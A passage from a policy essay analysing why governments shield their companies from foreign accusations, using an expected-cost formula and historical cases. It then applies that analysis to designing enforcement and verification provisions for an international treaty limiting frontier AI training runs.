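A rough formula helps to show how these factors combine. Let L be what the home government expects to lose by cooperating with outsiders, including harm to the company, secrets revealed and exposure of its own role. If it protects the company instead, it risks a penalty. Let q be the chance that outsiders prove the breach anyway, r the chance that other states then act, and C the cost they impose. The government protects the company when

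L > q × r × C.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 200, in arbitrary units, while q is 0.6 and r is 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60. This is less than L, so the government protects the company. If r rises to 0.9, the expected penalty becomes 108 and the government cooperates. The government switches when r passes about 0.83.

Better evidence alone would not change the decision in this example. With r at 0.5, even certain proof raises the expected penalty only to 100, which leaves the government indifferent. Because the terms are multiplied together, a very low value for one can offset high values for the others.

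Pakistan in 2004 illustrates this. After Khan's televised confession, outsiders hardly needed more proof of the sales, so q was close to 1. Losing American aid and weapons would have hurt Pakistan, so C was high. But Washington needed President Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda, so r was very small. If r was 0.05, even a C of 1,000 would have meant an expected penalty of only about 50. L was high because a foreign inquiry could have exposed secrets.

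Japan stopped protecting Toshiba Machine once doing so became riskier. In 1986 trade ministry officials believed the company's denials, so they had little reason to expect proof of a breach. By the spring of 1987 American intelligence had made proof more likely, and anger in Congress was making retaliation more likely. Retaliation could have done Japan enormous harm, while the country would lose little by punishing one subsidiary. The government kept defending the parent company, because punishing it would have hurt Japan much more and its involvement was less likely to be proved.

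This fit gives the formula only limited support, because nobody can measure L or r in advance, and anyone who knows the outcome can choose values that produce it. The formula treats a government as a single decision-maker, although British prosecutors and ministers disagreed for months over BAE. It also ignores how protection affects the other terms. A denial can make a breach harder to prove, and a threat to retaliate can discourage other states from acting.

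Foreign pressure can even raise L, as the American indictments probably did in Li's case. Officials may not weigh the consequences at all when a matter seems unimportant to them. The formula is most useful for working out which facts to look for.

### How r depends on the violator and the breach

How likely other states are to act depends heavily on who broke the rule. Under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and their allies have been almost immune to punishment. Russia vetoed Council action over chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. The United States and Russia missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other parties settled for closer reporting.

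The response also depends on the size of the breach. Large breaches tend to bring the measures a treaty prescribes, while small ones usually lead to quiet consultation, even where the treaty calls for something harsher. This can be sensible, since a minor lapse may not justify a crisis, but it also lets offenders argue that they are being treated inconsistently. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, warned that Iran had tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the agency reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

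A state with proof of a breach may also keep it secret. Declassified documents show that American leaders hid other countries' nuclear violations when they thought they could not reverse them and feared that publicity would lead more states to break the rules. In the formula, both q and r may therefore stay low even when outsiders have the evidence.

Anti-bribery enforcement provides the best evidence that a higher r changes what home governments do. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011), a statistical study of American prosecutions abroad, found that jurisdictions that had experienced one were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery rules. This association may not be causal, since American prosecutors may have been drawn to countries where enforcement was already becoming more likely. But there is a plausible mechanism. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*,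 a law review article, explains that foreign governments feared losing authority over their national champions to Washington, and that several changed their criminal law to take part in American cases.

That mechanism works partly through L. If a foreign prosecutor will punish a company whatever its home government does, shielding it does little good, and the home government may prefer to collect the fine and control the evidence itself.

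The findings on arms control are less encouraging for a limit on AI training. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, and a training run slightly over the limit would probably lead to talks.

### The terms applied to frontier developers

L would include any economic damage a government expected from penalizing a developer. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Rainey reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, and that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%. President Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well".

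The measured benefits are much smaller than the spending suggests. The United States imports most of the equipment, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that these imports roughly cancelled out AI investment's contribution to growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. His estimate leaves out productivity gains, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged that those were also small so far.

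A government that thought its prosperity depended on one developer would therefore be overestimating L. But officials act on what they believe, and a penalty could do more damage through the stock market than through lost sales. The damage could also spread to other companies. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Those three much larger American companies would have reason to lobby against a penalty that could cripple Anthropic.

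Military value raises L further. Contract records show close working ties between the Pentagon and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). But a government can more easily punish one supplier when it has several. In September 2026 Emil Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to competitors' in a little over six months, and he called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had also just added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

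Michael had helped to blacklist Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change as painless. Still, the Pentagon could evidently replace a leading developer within months. L would be higher if the offending model were far better than its competitors, or if enforcing the limit meant slowing the whole American industry.

Rivalry would make that second possibility especially damaging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that American and Chinese lawmakers already appeared to be backing away from more ambitious AI rules because each government feared falling behind the other. A government with this fear would see the loss of a banned model as a gain for its rival.

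The chance of proof, q, would probably be lower than in the older cases because a secret training run involves no shipments to intercept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements. A developer hiding a run from its own regulator would have to forge records and explain its power bills without help, but if its government were helping, the government could classify the site.

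Researchers disagree about how much outsiders could find out about a country's AI development. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which states are very unlikely to grant. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task), because its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers would reveal it.

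Both arguments have force, because detecting a secret project is different from proving a violation. Outsiders could probably detect a huge secret project, but proving that a known developer had exceeded a numerical limit would be much harder without the help of the developer's government. Outsiders would know roughly where to look, since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But much of that computing power does not go to the leading developers, and outsiders cannot tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers by electricity use alone.

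For an American developer, C could be very large but r would probably be small. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan could impose a devastating penalty by cutting off those chips, but it depends on American support for its security and would be very unlikely to do so.

Foreign customers have some leverage too. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. But foreign companies that use Anthropic's models would probably oppose a ban, as Toshiba's American customers did, and they would have few alternatives at home. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and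 France had very small shares, according to Epoch AI.

The position is almost the reverse for a Chinese developer. Washington would be eager to act, so r would be high. But it already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing would not escape those restrictions by giving up a developer, so they add little to C unless Washington can tighten them further. China's own chipmakers may also weaken the threat of chip restrictions over time, since Huawei's share of AI computing power is small but growing.

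These estimates are rough, but they suggest that either government would probably protect a developer that other states accused of exceeding a limit.

### The case against the prediction

An obvious objection is that AI differs from the older cases, in which other governments suffered most of the harm. Soviet submarines did not directly threaten Toshiba's shareholders, and Iranian missiles were not aimed at Dalian. A dangerous AI model could hurt the country that built it, in which case cooperating would benefit the home government. That benefit would reduce L and might make it negative.

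Katzke and Futerman develop this argument with a simple game in which two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore has no reason to race, since it would get 2 instead of 10. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. It would then have a strong reason to stop its own developers from racing.

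This depends on governments believing that the danger is real and that their rivals are showing restraint. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that doubts its rival's restraint. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build its own. A government that reasoned this way would want its developer to continue and would have a strong motive to hide the breach.

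A related objection is that governments do not treat a dangerous model like a lucrative export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), the stated concern was that Amazon researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic released new versions of both in November. The episode shows that the US government will interrupt sales of a valuable model when officials consider it dangerous.

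But no foreign government had accused Anthropic, and export controls exist largely to keep technology away from foreigners. A government with that motive could stop a model's release and still refuse international inspectors, much as Pakistan combined reform with secrecy. Fear of a catastrophe gives a government more reason to remove the danger than to admit the breach or accept a foreign penalty.

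Governments also discipline their own companies, as China did with Alibaba and the Pentagon with Anthropic, though those penalties served domestic aims. A developer still cannot take protection for granted, and Anthropic's stock market filing listed its conflict with the Trump administration as a risk to investors (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026).

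Germany's treatment of Siemens, one of its largest companies, is a better counterexample because it concerned bribery abroad. In 2008 Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements with the company, the first of their kind, according to anticor.world's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (2026). But American prosecutors were already acting, so r was close to 1. The case shows that a government will punish a national champion, but not that it would if it expected other states not to act.

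Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Li's long career gives some support to their suspicion of Beijing. But they are too confident about Washington, which paused most new foreign bribery cases in 2025 and has defended X and xAI against European authorities. American courts and state governments provide a check that China lacks, but they could enforce a treaty's limits only if American law gave them that power.

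AI also differs from the technologies in the older cases because it has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that such comparisons can still provide useful concepts and warnings about what is likely to fail. The older cases can likewise suggest which terms matter, but not what values those terms take for an AI developer.

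The objections narrow the prediction. A government would probably stop a training run it thought could harm its own country, but still keep outsiders from seeing the evidence. It would be more likely to protect the developer completely if the breach seemed harmless and useful. Many officials would see a run at four times the permitted size as an advantage, unless tests had shown the resulting model was dangerous.

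### What known scandals leave out

Most of the cases in the table became famous because a government resisted or delayed, so they are weak evidence of how often governments protect companies. If a ministry quietly stops a banned shipment and fines the exporter, foreign governments have nothing to protest and researchers may never hear of it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose companies break a rule 100 times, and their governments quietly correct 80 of the breaches and shield the company in the other 20. Outsiders learn of 10 of the shielded breaches but only 4 of the corrected ones. Governments then appear to shield the company in 71% of cases (10 of 14), although the true figure is 20%.

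Successful threats are even harder to see. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. Anyone who studied only the states that defied the sanctions would conclude that the sanctions did not work. Similarly, some governments may have restrained a company early because they expected r and C to be high, and no scandal followed.

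Bribery enforcement offers a partial check, because governments report their penalties whether or not a case becomes famous. By the end of 2024, parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention had imposed criminal penalties on at least 315 companies and 752 individuals for bribery abroad, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). That is far more enforcement than the few well-known scandals would suggest, but 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a penalty of any kind. The totals also include cases against foreign companies, which American prosecutors have often pursued, so they overstate how often governments punish their own companies.

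Known cases can also understate how often governments protect companies, because the most successful protection leaves no public record, particularly when a foreign government that knows about the breach keeps quiet. Nobody knows whether hidden protection is more or less common than hidden correction.

Because of this gap, the known scandals are a poor basis for estimating what share of all breaches governments would correct. They are a better guide to how a government behaves after a foreign state accuses one of its companies, since most involved such an accusation. A serious breach by a frontier developer could well prompt one, because there are few such companies and rival governments watch them closely.

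## Treaty designs that weaken the incentive to protect

A government protects an accused company when it expects to lose more by cooperating than by refusing. A treaty can make a breach easier to prove, have someone other than the home government decide whether one occurred, increase what the government loses by protecting the company, or reduce what it loses by cooperating. It can't make the government value its AI developers less. States have tried all four approaches in other fields, with mixed results. Because no treaty yet limits AI training, their effect on a frontier developer can only be inferred.

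### Proof without the home government's consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains one of the strongest rights of entry in arms control. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a private company's. The 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so the accused government would need 31 other states to vote to block the inspection.

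The Council's ordinary decisions, by contrast, need 28 votes to pass. In 2020 it adopted a decision against Syria over chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Two fewer votes in favour would have defeated it. If Syria had instead needed to stop a challenge inspection, the 12 states that did not support the decision would have been 19 votes short of the 31 required.

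Under an AI treaty with this rule, a rival government that suspected the invented developer of a run at four times the limit could have inspectors sent to the data centre. The home government could dispute which rooms and files they saw, but not the visit itself. The inspectors would not need to see the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a record of its chips' work and inspectors check parts of it by rerunning the work. They then assess whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a forbidden run. At 40% of top speed, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would occupy a million of Nvidia's H100 chips for nearly four months, which the operator would find difficult to explain away.

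Challenge inspections are weak because governments don't request them. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested one in its first 25 years, although several accused others of serious breaches. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Drawing on a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have not requested challenge inspections of violators with a great-power patron. An accusation can damage relations with the patron, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

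One proposal is to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and a formula would determine which anomalies start an inspection. Data centres do many kinds of legitimate work, so there would be false alarms, but these matter less when no government has accused another. The harder problem is agreeing on the formula, because each government would want one that rarely triggered inspections of its own companies.

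Automatic monitoring also depends on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include challenge inspections and five protect whistleblowers. A registry could build on work by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the more advanced technology, such as chips that securely record their own activity, still needs development. Until it is ready, on-site inspectors could do part of the monitoring.

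A government could still break its promise and refuse access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach, or create a presumption that the refusing state is hiding a forbidden activity. Secrecy would then count against the government. This would be unfair to a government with a real military secret in the building, unless it could rebut the presumption with other evidence.

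Employees can sometimes reveal violations that inspectors cannot see. CoCom learned of Toshiba Machine's sales from an employee of the trading firm that had arranged them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed protection for whistleblowers. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty would void confidentiality agreements that prevent employees from reporting a breach, oblige members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a violation by the state.

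The home government would probably see such a whistleblower as a spy, particularly if a rival offered the asylum. A treaty could reduce this concern by limiting protection to evidence of a breach and by having employees report to an international agency rather than to the rival. The MIRI draft does only part of this. Its technical body would protect whistleblowers' identities but would have to pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. A report about an American developer would therefore reach Washington, where officials might be able to guess who wrote it. The definition of a whistleblower in another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), covers anyone who reports to the state where the breach took place or to a trusted international agency. Reporting to the state is of little use if that state is protecting the company.

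### A finding the home government cannot veto

Good evidence is of little use if the home government alone decides what it proves. European data protection law offers a way round this problem. When a company operates across the European Union, the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office leads the case. For Meta, the American owner of Facebook, that country is Ireland, which gains jobs and tax revenue from the many technology companies based there. Ireland therefore has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a home government would.

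In 2022 the Irish regulator concluded that Meta was unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States. It proposed stopping the transfers without a fine, which it considered disproportionate. A few other national regulators objected, so the case went to the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit. In April 2023 the Board ordered the Irish regulator to fine Meta, and the next month it fined the company €1.2 billion. The Board can also require a regulator to investigate further. Ireland's regulator challenged that power in another case involving Meta, but the EU's General Court upheld the power in January 2025.

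An AI treaty could likewise leave the investigation to the developer's national regulator but require it to send a draft decision to its foreign counterparts. If they objected, a joint board would decide. This would work well against delay and light punishment but less well against concealment, because the board would depend largely on evidence the national regulator had collected.

EU countries already accept common laws and a common court, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting foreign regulators overrule its own. Yet both joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose dispute rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so since December 2019 a losing government has been able to avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that the WTO does not have the judges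 to hear. An AI treaty could prevent this tactic by keeping board members in office until their successors are appointed.

The board could apply the Rome Statute's test for proceedings meant to shield a suspect. The International Criminal Court, not the state, decides whether proceedings meet that test. Under Article 20, a sham trial at home does not prevent a second trial at the Court. A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop a government from using a token fine to protect a developer from a heavier penalty.

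The Court's examination of British soldiers' conduct in Iraq shows how difficult this test is to meet. In December 2020 its prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes against detainees. Over more than ten years, British investigators had examined thousands of allegations without sending any case to prosecution. The prosecutor still closed the examination because she could not establish that Britain had been shielding the soldiers. An investigation can end without prosecutions because it was a sham or because it found too little evidence. A treaty could avoid the need to prove intent by presuming unwillingness once a deadline passes, unless the home government shows a good reason for the delay.

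### Penalties that are harder to escape

A treaty could also make a state pay for its companies' breaches. The Liability Convention of 1972 already comes close to this. It requires a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if a private company owns it. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978, though the Soviet state owned that satellite.

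Automatic liability for breaches in AI training could backfire by giving the government its own reason to hide them. In the earlier example, a government loses 100 by cooperating and an average of 60 by protecting the company, with a 60% chance that outsiders prove the breach. Suppose the state is also fined 100 for the breach itself. A government that cooperates is certain to pay the fine, so its loss rises to 200. A government that protects the company pays only if outsiders prove the breach, so its average loss rises to 120. The advantage of protecting the company therefore doubles from 40 to 80.

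If the fine instead punishes a failure to investigate, cooperating still costs 100 and protection costs 120, so the government cooperates. A treaty might give a government 30 days to open a case and 90 days to hand over the relevant records, then fine it for each day of delay. The EU's highest court imposed a daily penalty of this kind in October 2021, when it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. An AI treaty would have no such funds unless its members had paid deposits in advance.

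A government could meet a deadline with a superficial investigation, so this design would also need a board that could reject one.

Members can make penalties more certain by agreeing on them beforehand. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the parties should settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included such a rule, known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief for Iran, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Each government still chose whether to apply them, however, and Russia and China refused to recognize them.

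A very heavy penalty on one company can lead the head of its home government to intervene. In 2017 ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. The US Commerce Department later found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and in April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Xi raised the case with President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China. On 13 May Trump tweeted that the two were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast".

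Washington lifted the seven-year ban in July, after about three months. ZTE first had to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The ban threatened the company's survival, which gave Xi a strong reason to intervene, and one government could lift it alone, which let Trump use it as a bargaining chip. A treaty penalty would be more durable if the company could survive it and only a joint body could waive it.

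These examples also bear on whether a treaty should penalize the company or the state. A fine on the developer affects the people who decided to break the limit, while penalizing the state influences whether it protects them. A treaty could use both in sequence, with the home government fining its developer and the state paying a penalty only if it failed to do so.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making a country's trade depend on how it regulates AI. A new International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could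 also stop selling chips to those countries. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Trade penalties would then apply unless governments acted to stop them.

These treaty designs borrow mainly from aviation, shipping and financial regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses states against the same standards and can restrict airlines from those that fall short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

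Certification could lead businesses to lobby against protecting a developer. When the United States threatened Toshiba, the company's American customers lobbied for leniency. But if a country risked losing its certification over one developer, its other AI companies and chip buyers would have reason to lobby their government to hand over the evidence. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with trade or finance provisions are more likely to achieve their aims.

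An audit of a whole country could miss a single protected company, because a government might have good laws and enforce them against small firms but exempt its national champion. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, tries to deal with this by checking results as well as laws. Auditors of an AI treaty could do the same.

A more serious problem is that some countries are too important to exclude. Few governments would cut themselves off from American AI, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the stricter system. Partial downgrades might help. The FAA stopped Mexican airlines from expanding but did not ban them, which hurt the airlines without causing much immediate harm to American passengers. A similar measure against a country that protected its developer could leave existing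 AI services running but deny the country's companies new public contracts abroad.

### Making cooperation less costly

Governments refuse most firmly when they have secrets to protect, so protecting those secrets may do more to win their cooperation than raising penalties. Inspectors have worked under rules that limit what they see before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither group needed to see how the other side built its missiles. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can cover equipment and withhold papers during a challenge inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

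Inspectors at a data centre could examine records of how much computing each job had used without copying the model. The MIRI draft would let officials see training code and data under supervision but bar them from removing storage devices. Daley points out that even limited records can reveal military secrets, such as how quickly a country can mobilize its chips. He describes a vicious circle in which fear of espionage restricts access, restricted access leaves doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

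No design removes this conflict completely. Daley recommends that both sides test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, measuring what it detects and what secrets it exposes. A government that had seen the equipment work would find it harder to use espionage as an excuse. The accused government should also be able to check what inspectors have collected and kept.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a more speculative way to reduce intrusive monitoring. States would build AI agents that followed instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent might refuse to help a government conceal a training run, but outsiders would still have to verify that the government was using the agents it had promised to use.

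Smaller penalties for smaller breaches also make governments more willing to cooperate. If a training run 5% over the limit brought the same penalty as one at four times the limit, a government would have little reason to admit even an accident. Daley suggests penalties that start with closer inspection and escalate to suspended market access. Companies might treat the first step as a routine business expense, so penalties would need to rise quickly for repeated or hidden breaches.

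Governments that report a breach themselves could receive a further reduction in penalties. In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without the government's knowledge. South Korea had recently accepted wider inspection rights, which made discovery more likely. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. An AI treaty could similarly reduce a company's fine if it promptly reported its own prohibited training run, and spare the state any penalty if the state passed on the report and opened an investigation.

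Such leniency can look like favouritism, and Iran tried to exploit that appearance. Leniency written into the treaty would be easier to defend than leniency a board granted to a friendly government. It should also end once inspectors start asking questions, because companies would otherwise wait to see whether anyone noticed a violation.

A treaty could also forbid certain excuses for shielding a company, as the anti-bribery convention does with economic ones. That convention does not mention national security, which allowed Britain to cite it when ending the BAE investigation. But a complete ban on security arguments would be unrealistic for AI, because almost any leading model has military uses. The treaty could instead let a government cite security to limit what inspectors see, but not to cancel the investigation or the penalty.

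Someone other than the government making a security claim would have to judge whether it was genuine. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review Russia's use of a security exception in a dispute with Ukraine, and then accepted Russia's claim on the facts. The United States insists that each state is the sole judge of its own security. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States refused to change them. The same disagreement would probably arise over AI, so negotiators should agree on who decides before the first case.

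### What the published drafts leave out

Published drafts contain far more detail on detecting breaches than on making governments punish their own companies. Under the MIRI draft, each member would have to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations within its jurisdiction, and halt and report any it discovered. Each member would also create an agency that could penalize companies and researchers severely enough to deter forbidden research. If another member raised a concern, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.

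These provisions leave most of the important choices to the home government. The draft's articles on training, research and disputes set no minimum penalty for companies and no deadline for investigating them. They contain no test for sham proceedings and no reduced penalty for a company that reports itself. They also do not prevent a government from citing jobs or military needs to justify leniency.

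The largest gap is that the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers, could each block an inspection of their own companies. Any challenge inspection or finding of a violation would need the unanimous agreement of an Executive Council, which would initially consist of those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused government has no vote on the matter.

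The draft partly offsets this weakness. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any run above 10²² operations, so challenge inspections would matter mainly for undeclared sites. Each country would also keep using its own intelligence services to look for violations. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example for negotiators to revise, and they leave many details to annexes.

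They also assume that governments would sign only once convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that believed this would have little wish to protect a company trying to build it. But the draft's limit on computing is so low that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. Officials might struggle to see a company that trained a similar model as a threat to human survival.

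The 2023 compute cap draft would have each state "prohibit the civilian or military development" of dangerous AI and would start negotiations on an international agency to enforce the treaty. Trager and colleagues address governments' protection of their companies more directly, because a country that failed to enforce its rules could lose its certification. But they leave national regulators to punish individual companies. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave penalties and sovereignty out of their comparison. Research on enforcing AI treaties has largely focused on the technology.

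### When the protector is a great power

The United States and China have rejected international rulings against them. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in arbitration over its claims in the South China Sea and rejected the ruling in 2016. Voting rules can remove a great power's veto inside a treaty body, as the snapback mechanism did for sanctions on Iran, but they can't force other governments to carry out the body's decisions.

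A great power can also withdraw from the treaty. Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests, and the country decides for itself whether they do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, less than most of the agreements it cites require, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A government accused of protecting a developer could then leave before a slow investigation had finished, so investigations would need deadlines shorter than the notice period. Under general treaty law, a state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but any penalty would still have to be collected.

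The MIRI draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. These would make protecting a developer very risky. But a government worried enough about its rival to protect a developer would be unlikely to give that rival control over its data centres. Finke assumes that great powers would have no such control over each other and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

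The MIRI draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence. Threatening a nuclear-armed state this way would be extremely dangerous, and few would believe the threat if one company had only modestly exceeded a limit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating responses, from sanctions to cyberattacks and seizing or disabling hardware. Even the milder measures would be hard to use against the United States or China, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on one or both of them.

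The treaty designs most likely to withstand a home government that shields its companies are those that don't require a decision against that government after a breach. Monitors already stationed in a data centre can gather evidence before the government has anything to hide, although it can still expel them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, had no monitors after 2001, when its inspections ended as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, but the United States no longer had the right to inspect Russian sites. It restricted exports to the missile's designer in 2017 and left the treaty in 2019.

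The other great power may also be able to respond in kind. If Washington shielded a developer, Beijing could suspend some of its own obligations without anyone's permission. Each side could then keep retaliating until the treaty's limit collapsed, so the response would have to leave that limit in place. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States then withheld data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would respect the limits on warheads. Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026.
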